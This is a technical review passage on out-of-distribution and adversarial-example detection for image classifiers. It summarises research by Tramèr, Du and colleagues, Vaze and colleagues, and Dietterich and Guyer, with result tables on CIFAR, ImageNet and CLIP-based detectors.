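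Yet the model is very close to the true joint distribution by the usual measure, KL divergence, which is about 0.006 nats in one direction and 0.0005 in the other. The error inside the ball adds little to either figure because only one in 1,000 members of class 1 occurs there.

The construction depends on high dimension. In two dimensions, a shell of width 0.1 increases the area by only 21%, so the model would still classify inputs in the ball correctly. As d grows, the volume ratio (1 + Δ)ᵈ increases exponentially, and the model assigns the wrong label with increasing confidence. This mistake adds at most about a × d × log(1 + Δ) to the KL divergence, which grows only in proportion to d. A large enough d and a small enough a can therefore bring the model as close to the true distribution as desired while the attack still works.

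Fetaya and colleagues conclude that even a nearly perfect joint model has no general guarantee. They do not show that every accurate model has this weakness, and photographs may not be distributed like the inputs in their example. They leave open whether real classifiers are vulnerable because of the models or because of the data.

### Detecting altered inputs is about as hard as classifying them

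*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a limit that applies to all detectors, whether or not they use a joint model. A classifier that can also reject inputs counts as robust on an example up to a distance ε if it classifies the original input correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within that distance.

One can turn such a detector into a classifier that never rejects and is robust up to ε/2. If the detector accepts an altered input, the classifier outputs the detector's label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and outputs the detector's label for that input.

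This search always succeeds on examples where the detector is robust, because the original input lies within ε/2 of the altered one and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different input first, but that input is also within ε/2 of the altered one. It is therefore within ε of the original, where every label the detector outputs is correct.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector that rejects an input if any other input within ε/2 has a different predicted class. If an altered input within ε of the original is misclassified, the detector rejects it, because the midpoint between the two is within ε/2 of the altered input and is classified correctly. However, this detector may reject more unaltered inputs, since it accepts one only if the classifier predicts the same class everywhere within ε/2 of it.

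So to recognise reliably that an altered dog does not fit the label "cat", a system needs enough information to identify it as a dog when the alteration is at most half as large. The classifier produced by the reduction is impractical, because searching exhaustively around each input is infeasible for a neural network, but it needs no additional training data. Tramèr argues that robust classification seems to be limited more by a shortage of data than of computation, so a claim of excellent detection deserves as much scepticism as the equivalent claim about classification.

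He examined 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. The table gives three of his comparisons. He calculated the detector figures, which are lower bounds, from the published error rates. Distances on the 255 scale limit the change to each colour value, while the others are Euclidean distances between images.

| Detector | Data | Distance ε | Implied robust accuracy | Best classifier at ε/2 |
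|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | MNIST | 8.9 | at least 74% | 0% |

On MNIST, the permitted change was larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. No detector can be robust to changes that large, because they could turn one real digit into another.

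Most of the papers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and detectors generally perform worse against attackers who know how they work.

Results for provably robust methods closely match the reduction. On CIFAR-10, the best such classifier that Tramèr considered had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% for changes of up to 4/255, and a detector had 37% for changes of up to 8/255. At 8/255 for the classifier and 16/255 for the detector, the figures were 33% and 32%. The proof requires the size of a change to behave like a distance. The usual measure of a patch's size does not, so the theorem does not cover attacks that replace a patch of the image.

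## How much labels help, and when they do harm

Most of the detectors described so far start from a network trained with class labels, even when they don't use the labels to compute their scores. To measure what the labels contribute, one can train the same network with and without them and compare how well each version separates in-distribution (ID) from out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs.

### The same training with and without labels

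In *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Du, Sun and Li (2024) made this comparison using contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to the two members of a "positive pair" and different features to other inputs. Without labels, a positive pair is two altered versions of one image, such as two crops. Labels add pairs made from altered versions of different images in the same class.

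To analyse the difference, they treat every altered image as a node in a graph. Without labels, the link between x and x′ has the weight

w(x,x′) = average over images i of T(x|i) T(x′|i),

where T(x|i) is the probability that altering image i produces x. With labels, the weight becomes

φᵤ w(x,x′) + φₗ Σₖ qₖ(x) qₖ(x′),

where qₖ(x) is the probability of producing x by altering a random image of class k. The constants φᵤ and φₗ set the importance of the two terms.

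Suppose there are 1,000 photographs, 100 of them of cats, and each has ten equally likely crops that no other photograph can produce. Without labels, each cat crop has links with a total weight of 0.0001, all to crops of the same photograph. If both constants are 1, the labels add links with a total weight of 0.001 to each cat crop, and 99% of this weight goes to crops of other cat photographs, so labels connect different photographs of the same class.

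The features come from the leading eigenvectors of the normalised weight matrix, and minimising a particular contrastive loss gives the same features up to scaling. An OOD image's links to ID images determine its features. A linear classifier, called a linear probe, is then trained to separate ID from OOD features.

Du and colleagues prove that the improvement from labels, measured by a bound on the probe's error, is at least proportional to

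[1 + B(2N² − A)] Q.

Here N is the number of ID nodes, A is the sum of the squared weights between ID nodes without labels, and B is the same sum for links between OOD and ID nodes. Q measures how strongly ID images are connected to the labelled images of the classes. The formula gives three conditions under which labels should help most:

- ID images have few links without labels (A is small).
- OOD images are closely linked to ID images (B is large), as in near OOD detection.
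- ID images have strong links to the labelled classes (Q is large).

For example, a network trained on two breeds of cat may need labels to separate them from a third breed, but not from dogs.

The researchers tested this with a ResNet-18 and CIFAR-100 as ID data. In one test, they trained the probe on 75% of each OOD dataset and tested it on the rest. In another, they trained it on 300,000 random images, so none of its training data came from the OOD datasets used for testing. The table gives percentages.

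| OOD data | AUROC, same outliers: no labels | AUROC, same outliers: labels | FPR95, other outliers: no labels | FPR95, other outliers: labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (near) | 85.93 | 89.01 | 94.5 | 91.1 |
| SVHN | 99.96 | 99.97 | 75.6 | 68.7 |
| Textures | 99.80 | 99.86 | 86.4 | 86.4 |
| Places365 | 99.98 | 99.99 | 75.4 | 66.6 |
| LSUN, resized | 99.95 | 99.91 | 83.6 | 74.1 |
| LSUN, cropped | 99.20 | 99.35 | 63.4 | 51.4 |

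When training and testing used the same outliers, labels raised the AUROC by 3.1 points on near OOD images and hardly changed it elsewhere. When the outliers differed, labels raised the AUROC by 12.3 points, to 67.7%, on near OOD images and by about 6 points on far OOD images.

Whether labels help more with near or far OOD images depends on the measure. With other outliers, labels lowered FPR95 by only 3.5 points on near OOD images but by an average of 7.4 points on far ones. Even with labels, the probe accepted 91% of the near OOD images, not much better than the 95% that random scores would accept.

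How much labels help also depends on the in-distribution data. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and other outliers for training the probe, labels raised the AUROC by 6.7 points on SVHN and by 5.8 points on CIFAR-100, the near out-of-distribution dataset. On textures, they lowered it slightly.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem gives a lower bound on the difference between two upper bounds on the probe's error, with and without labels. It does not compare the actual errors. For example, labels could reduce the upper bound from 0.5 to 0.3 while the actual error rises from 0.1 to 0.2.

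Du and colleagues argue that the upper bound behaves like the error itself. Their formula was fairly accurate in a simulation with three classes of 40 points. It predicted an improvement of at least 0.07 when the calculated value was 0.09, and at least 0.56 when it was 0.61. But the simulation follows the graph model, so it does not test how well that model describes photographs.

The first condition also always holds, because A is less than 2N². The formula is therefore always positive, so the theorem cannot be used to predict when labels will do harm. The proof is about how the bound starts to change as φₗ increases from zero, so it is most informative when the labels have little influence.

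The experiments on photographs support the theorem only weakly. On SVHN, the probe had an error of 0.02 without labels, so labels could reduce it very little. Du and colleagues found that the benefit of labels grew from 0.01 to 0.09 as A fell during training. But other properties of the features also change during training, so this does not show that the fall in A caused the increase.

Another problem is that the probe learns from OOD examples. Its result shows whether the features contain enough information to separate those examples from ID images, but a detector trained only on normal data has no OOD examples to learn which features to use.

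### Scoring without outliers

Du and colleagues therefore also tested a nearest-neighbour score, which needs no outliers and measures how far an image is from the training images in feature space. The table gives AUROC values in percent. "Near OOD" means CIFAR-100 when CIFAR-10 is the ID dataset, and CIFAR-10 when CIFAR-100 is the ID dataset.

| OOD data | CIFAR-10, no labels | CIFAR-10, labels | CIFAR-100, no labels | CIFAR-100, labels |
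|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near OOD | 82.0 | 90.9 | 58.6 | 74.3 |
| SVHN | 88.1 | 97.8 | 93.9 | 86.3 |
| Textures | 78.3 | 92.9 | 61.7 | 81.1 |
| Places365 | 86.9 | 92.7 | 70.7 | 85.3 |
| LSUN, resized | 85.9 | 92.8 | 57.9 | 85.9 |
| LSUN, cropped | 93.2 | 95.0 | 75.5 | 83.2 |

Labels helped in 11 of the 12 comparisons, often by more than 10 points. These results are better evidence for the value of labels than the probe's results, because the detector had no access to outliers. However, the largest gain, 28 points, was on far OOD images.

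The exception was SVHN with CIFAR-100 as ID data, where labels lowered the AUROC by 7.5 points and raised the FPR95 from 27% to 55%. Training with labels may have removed features that distinguish house numbers from objects but do not help to classify the objects. This would fit Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding that SVHN images stand out mostly in directions with little class information. But it does not explain why labels helped so much on SVHN when CIFAR-10 was the ID dataset.

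Du and colleagues cite three earlier methods that also detected OOD inputs much better when trained with labels. CSI uses contrastive learning and treats strongly altered images, such as rotated ones, as different from the originals. SSD combines contrastive features with the Mahalanobis distance. The third method is the nearest-neighbour score used above.

### Better classifiers and unseen classes

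Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found in *Open-Set Recognition* that networks that classify better usually also detect unseen classes better, as one might expect if labels teach a network features that are useful for detection. On the standard open set datasets, the correlation between accuracy on known classes and AUROC for detecting unseen ones was 0.95.

They then tested many kinds of ImageNet-trained networks on 1,000 unknown classes close in meaning to the known ones and 1,000 distant from them. The correlation was 0.88 for the close classes and 0.63 for the distant ones. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 for both.

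Next, they improved the ordinary softmax classifier with longer training, more varied image alterations and label smoothing, which makes the training targets slightly less certain. The table compares the improved classifier's AUROC scores, in percent, with those of two specialised methods. OpenHybrid estimates the density of a classifier's features. ARPL + CS learns points that represent what does not belong to each class, and trains on artificial examples of unknown classes.

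| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR+50 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax, earlier training | 88.6 | 67.7 | 80.5 | 57.7 |
| Maximum softmax, better training | 96.0 | 90.1 | 94.0 | 82.7 |
| Maximum logit, better training | 97.1 | 93.6 | 96.5 | 83.0 |
| OpenHybrid | 94.7 | 95.0 | 95.5 | 79.3 |
| ARPL + CS | 96.7 | 91.0 | 95.1 | 78.2 |
| ARPL + CS, better training | 96.8 | 93.9 | 96.7 | 82.5 |

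Better training added 25 points to the softmax baseline on Tiny ImageNet. Across six datasets, the maximum logit and the improved ARPL + CS differed by only 0.03 points on average. Vaze and colleagues could not reproduce OpenHybrid's published results under the same conditions, probably because the original model was trained for much longer.

These results cast doubt on earlier comparisons in open set recognition. C2AE, which reconstructs an image under each possible label, seemed far better than the softmax on CIFAR-10, but its AUROC of 89.5% is slightly below the softmax's 90.1% with better training. C2AE might also improve with better training, but the original comparison cannot show how much of its advantage came from trying each label.

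Vaze and colleagues explain the correlation through calibration. With unlimited data, the usual classification loss leads to probabilities that match the true class frequencies. More accurate classifiers should therefore have more reliable confidence, which can help to recognise unknown classes. However, calibration only concerns inputs from the known classes, so even a perfectly calibrated classifier can be confident about an input from outside them.

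The correlation is also less general than it first appeared. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways and found that accuracy was an unreliable indicator of OOD detection performance. Some of the networks were trained adversarially or pre-trained without labels, which can change the features in ways that accuracy does not measure.

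In *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, another set of object photographs, leaving out one class at a time. Differences in accuracy did not predict which left-out class the network would detect best. But as each network trained, detection tended to improve in roughly the same pattern as accuracy. Better training can therefore help a given detector, even if accuracy is a poor way to choose between networks or tasks.

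Unknown classes are much harder to detect when they are similar to known ones. For a dataset of bird species, Vaze and colleagues measured this similarity using 312 attributes, such as the shape of the bill. The maximum logit had an AUROC of 88.3% on dissimilar species and 79.3% on similar ones. On ImageNet, choosing more similar classes lowered the AUROC by 5 to 6 points, whereas increasing the number of unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.6 points. The earlier measure of openness is based on the number of classes and not their similarity, so it doesn't reflect most of the difficulty.

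### Detecting the absence of familiar features

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that logit-based detectors succeed because unknown objects lack familiar features, not because the network detects anything new in them. In support, the paper reports that images of unknown classes produce shorter feature vectors and fewer strongly activated features.

Suppose a network has three features that detect pointed ears, a dog's muzzle and wheels, and it uses them directly as the logits for cat, dog and car. The values in this table are invented.

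| Photograph | Cat | Dog | Car | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6.00 |
| Raccoon | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2.41 |
| Dog and raccoon | 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6.02 |

Both scores easily identify the raccoon on its own as unusual. But when a dog is also present, the maximum logit is the same as for the dog alone, and the energy score makes the photograph look slightly more normal. The network has no feature for what is unusual about a raccoon, so the raccoon cannot lower the score.

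This is a failure only if the user wants to know about the raccoon. If the task is to name one known object in the photograph, "dog" is a correct answer. A self-driving car, however, needs to notice an unfamiliar object even when familiar ones are nearby.

The hypothesis fits the results of Vaze and colleagues, who replaced the maximum softmax probability with the maximum logit because the softmax removes much of the information about the size of the features. This change improved the AUROC on all six datasets. The hypothesis also fits the earlier observation that blank images produce short features.

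The hypothesis does not cover every detector that uses a trained network. The Mahalanobis distance can detect unusual values in directions that the classifier hardly uses, and something new in the image can cause these values. The hypothesis is also hard to apply to unknown classes that share most of their features with known ones. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", because the network misclassifies them as known classes with high confidence.

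More varied training could reduce both problems. A network that has learned to recognise many animals, including raccoons, has features that respond to raccoons even if a later classifier has no raccoon class. But a detector must still determine which of the network's features indicate an anomaly.

### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

A broader objection is that class labels train a network for a task other than anomaly detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that feature-based detectors measure only whether an input's features are unusual, and logit-based detectors measure only whether the classifier is unsure which known class to choose. Neither directly estimates the probability that the input comes from a different distribution.

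In one experiment, a ResNet-18 trained to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy but gave dogs almost the same features as cats. This is an example of feature collapse, and it happened because nothing in the training required the network to separate the two. The Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

They then looked for the same problem in four networks trained on ImageNet. For each OOD dataset, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate ID features from OOD features. Even the oracle made many errors on the harder datasets, so the two kinds of images had overlapping features.

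A second problem was that detectors used too many irrelevant features. Reducing the features to the number of principal components (between 32 and 256) that worked best for each OOD dataset raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. However, the components that best detected one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing what kind of anomaly to expect.

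Logit-based detectors also perform poorly on ambiguous images. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, which lowers a classifier's confidence even though the photographs are normal. Logit-based scores separated these photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%. Across 14 networks, the common logit-based scores accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average when they accepted 95% of ID images.

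The paper also tests several proposed remedies:

- **Adding a class for outliers.** A network learned to distinguish keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "OOD". It recognised bottles and cans as OOD, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.
- **Training for uncertainty on outliers.** Outlier Exposure improved detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of known classes.
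- **Measuring uncertainty about the model.** Some methods flag inputs on which several plausible models disagree. With more ID data, the plausible models become more alike, so this disagreement can disappear even though OOD inputs still exist.

Some of these findings are less damaging than they look. The oracle learns from OOD examples, so we should not expect an ordinary detector to match it. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which OOD distributions matter. This also applies to detectors trained without labels, and is consistent with the impossibility results of Fang and colleagues.

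The oracle's error is an estimate of the unavoidable error for detectors that use the same features, not a strict limit, although the paper calls it irreducible. The oracle can only draw a flat boundary between ID and OOD features, and a detector with a curved boundary might separate them better.

Whether some results count as failures also depends on how OOD is defined. In one test on text, a model learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Logit-based scores accepted as in-distribution over 95% of examples from SNLI, which the researchers treated as OOD. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so someone who only wants to detect new classes might want these examples accepted.

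*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) shows that a very low score may have a different cause, an error in the test data rather than a weakness in the detector. One near OOD benchmark included a class the model had been trained on, so it penalised detectors for treating that class as normal. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. The paper describes its findings as complementary to the broader objection, because it also finds a gap between ordinary detectors and an oracle.

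The objection is strongest against the claim that a classifier can detect any foreign input. It is weaker if the user mainly wants to find new classes that resemble the known ones. In that case, the labels give useful information about which differences matter, but they cannot ensure that the network learns all of them.

### New classes or changes in image quality

Ahmed and Courville argue that one cannot define an anomaly without specifying the task. A bed in a kitchen is unusual if the task is to recognise scenes, but a system meant to recognise objects should still identify the bed and ignore its unusual surroundings.

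Some researchers distinguish semantic changes, which affect what the task is about, from non-semantic ones, such as a different camera or stronger image compression. For object recognition, they want a system to flag new kinds of objects but work normally when only the image quality changes. Class labels help because training with them tends to make the network ignore differences within a class.

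The same training is a disadvantage when image quality is the concern. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a scanner has developed a fault. A classifier that gives the right diagnosis despite the fault may also produce normal features and confident predictions for the faulty scans. A detector trained without labels, or one that uses earlier layers of the network, may retain more evidence of the fault.

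Many benchmarks mix the two kinds of change. A detector can distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers or scenes using simple image statistics, without recognising any objects. Ahmed and Courville found that very simple methods performed reasonably well on such tests. They also pointed out that Tiny ImageNet contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are known classes in CIFAR-10. Unless researchers remove these images, a detector that correctly recognises their classes gets a worse score.

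Ahmed and Courville instead recommend leaving out one class of a dataset at a time and testing whether the detector can find it. The known and unknown images then come from the same collection, so the detector gets less help from differences in cameras or collection methods. For harder tests, they chose small groups of related ImageNet classes: 12 kinds of dog, 10 of car, 9 of snake, 6 of spider and 6 of fungus.

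These tests can also reveal feature collapse. If a training set contains only one kind of furry animal, a network may recognise it by its fur alone and so fail to flag a new furry animal with a different shape as anomalous.

Ahmed and Courville tried to prevent this by adding a second training task, predicting how far an image has been rotated, which needs no class labels and encourages a network to learn about shape and position. The added task raised classification accuracy from 95.9% to 96.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.5% to 89.0% on STL-10. It also improved detection of left-out classes. Class labels therefore work better when combined with another source of information about the images.

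### What labels add to pre-trained features

Large pre-trained models learn from far more images than the ID training set contains, so their features can describe objects that a small classifier would never learn to distinguish. Labels therefore matter less for learning features, but a detector still needs information about which classes count as normal.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* examined how much larger models help. One of them, DINOv2 ViT-G/14, learned from a very large image collection without class labels. Detection generally improved with larger models and more pre-training. But on ImageNet-OOD, a difficult set of new classes, the oracle still had an error of more than 5% with ViT-G/14, and the best ordinary detector did worse. Using OOD examples to select the most useful features closed much of the gap between the detector and the oracle, so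 the features contained information that the detectors did not use.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) shows how much the type of anomaly matters. It uses eight datasets, each containing one kind of image, and a teacher network whose features guide how a classifier is trained. Applying the Mahalanobis distance directly to the teacher's features gave an average FPR95 of 1.09% on images from other domains but 81.21% on new classes from the same domain, compared with 95% for random scores.

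Strong general features can therefore almost solve far OOD detection but help little with near OOD detection. The paper's guided training improved average results on both, although some logit-based scores worsened on individual datasets. Contrastive training with labels was not reliable either. The paper describes detecting new classes within a single domain as largely unsolved.

Fine-tuning a pre-trained model with labels can make its features more useful for near OOD detection, and Ren and colleagues found large gains from doing this in their experiments.

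Results from pre-trained models can be hard to interpret because the pre-training data may include the supposedly unknown classes. Vaze and colleagues found that a Vision Transformer detected unknown ImageNet classes better than its accuracy would predict, but it had been pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet that contained some of those classes. For those classes, the test measured whether the model could exclude a class it had seen before, which may be easier than recognising that a class is new.

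Image-text models such as CLIP need even less labelled data. They learn from captioned images and place images and texts in the same feature space, where a photograph of a cat should lie close to the text "a photo of a cat". To build a classifier, one writes such a text for each known class and measures its similarity to the image, so the class names replace the labelled training images. Maximum concept matching, which Yifei Ming and colleagues proposed in 2022, applies a softmax to these similarities and uses the largest value as the detection score.

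The softmax has the same weakness here as in an ordinary classifier. The table gives invented similarities for two photographs. The softmax multiplies each similarity by 100.

| Photograph | "Cat" | "Dog" | "Horse" | Largest softmax value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| Raccoon | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.98 |

The raccoon is less similar to every class name by the same amount, so the softmax value does not change. The largest similarity would distinguish the two photographs, but in real data similarities may also vary for reasons unrelated to the class, such as the style of the image.

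Another solution is to add names of things outside the known classes. If the text "a photo of a raccoon" has a similarity of 0.31 to the raccoon photograph and 0.22 to the cat photograph, the three known classes together receive a probability of about 0.001 for the raccoon photograph and more than 0.999 for the cat photograph. The additional names describe possible foreign inputs, as the background distribution does in the optimal rule for refusal. They help most when one of them is similar to the actual anomaly.

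Such a model can learn from class names which objects are normal, but little about how those objects normally look. To detect a faulty camera, a system would also need normal images for comparison. Names can be ambiguous too. "Crane" may mean a bird or a machine, and a few labelled images would show which one the user means.
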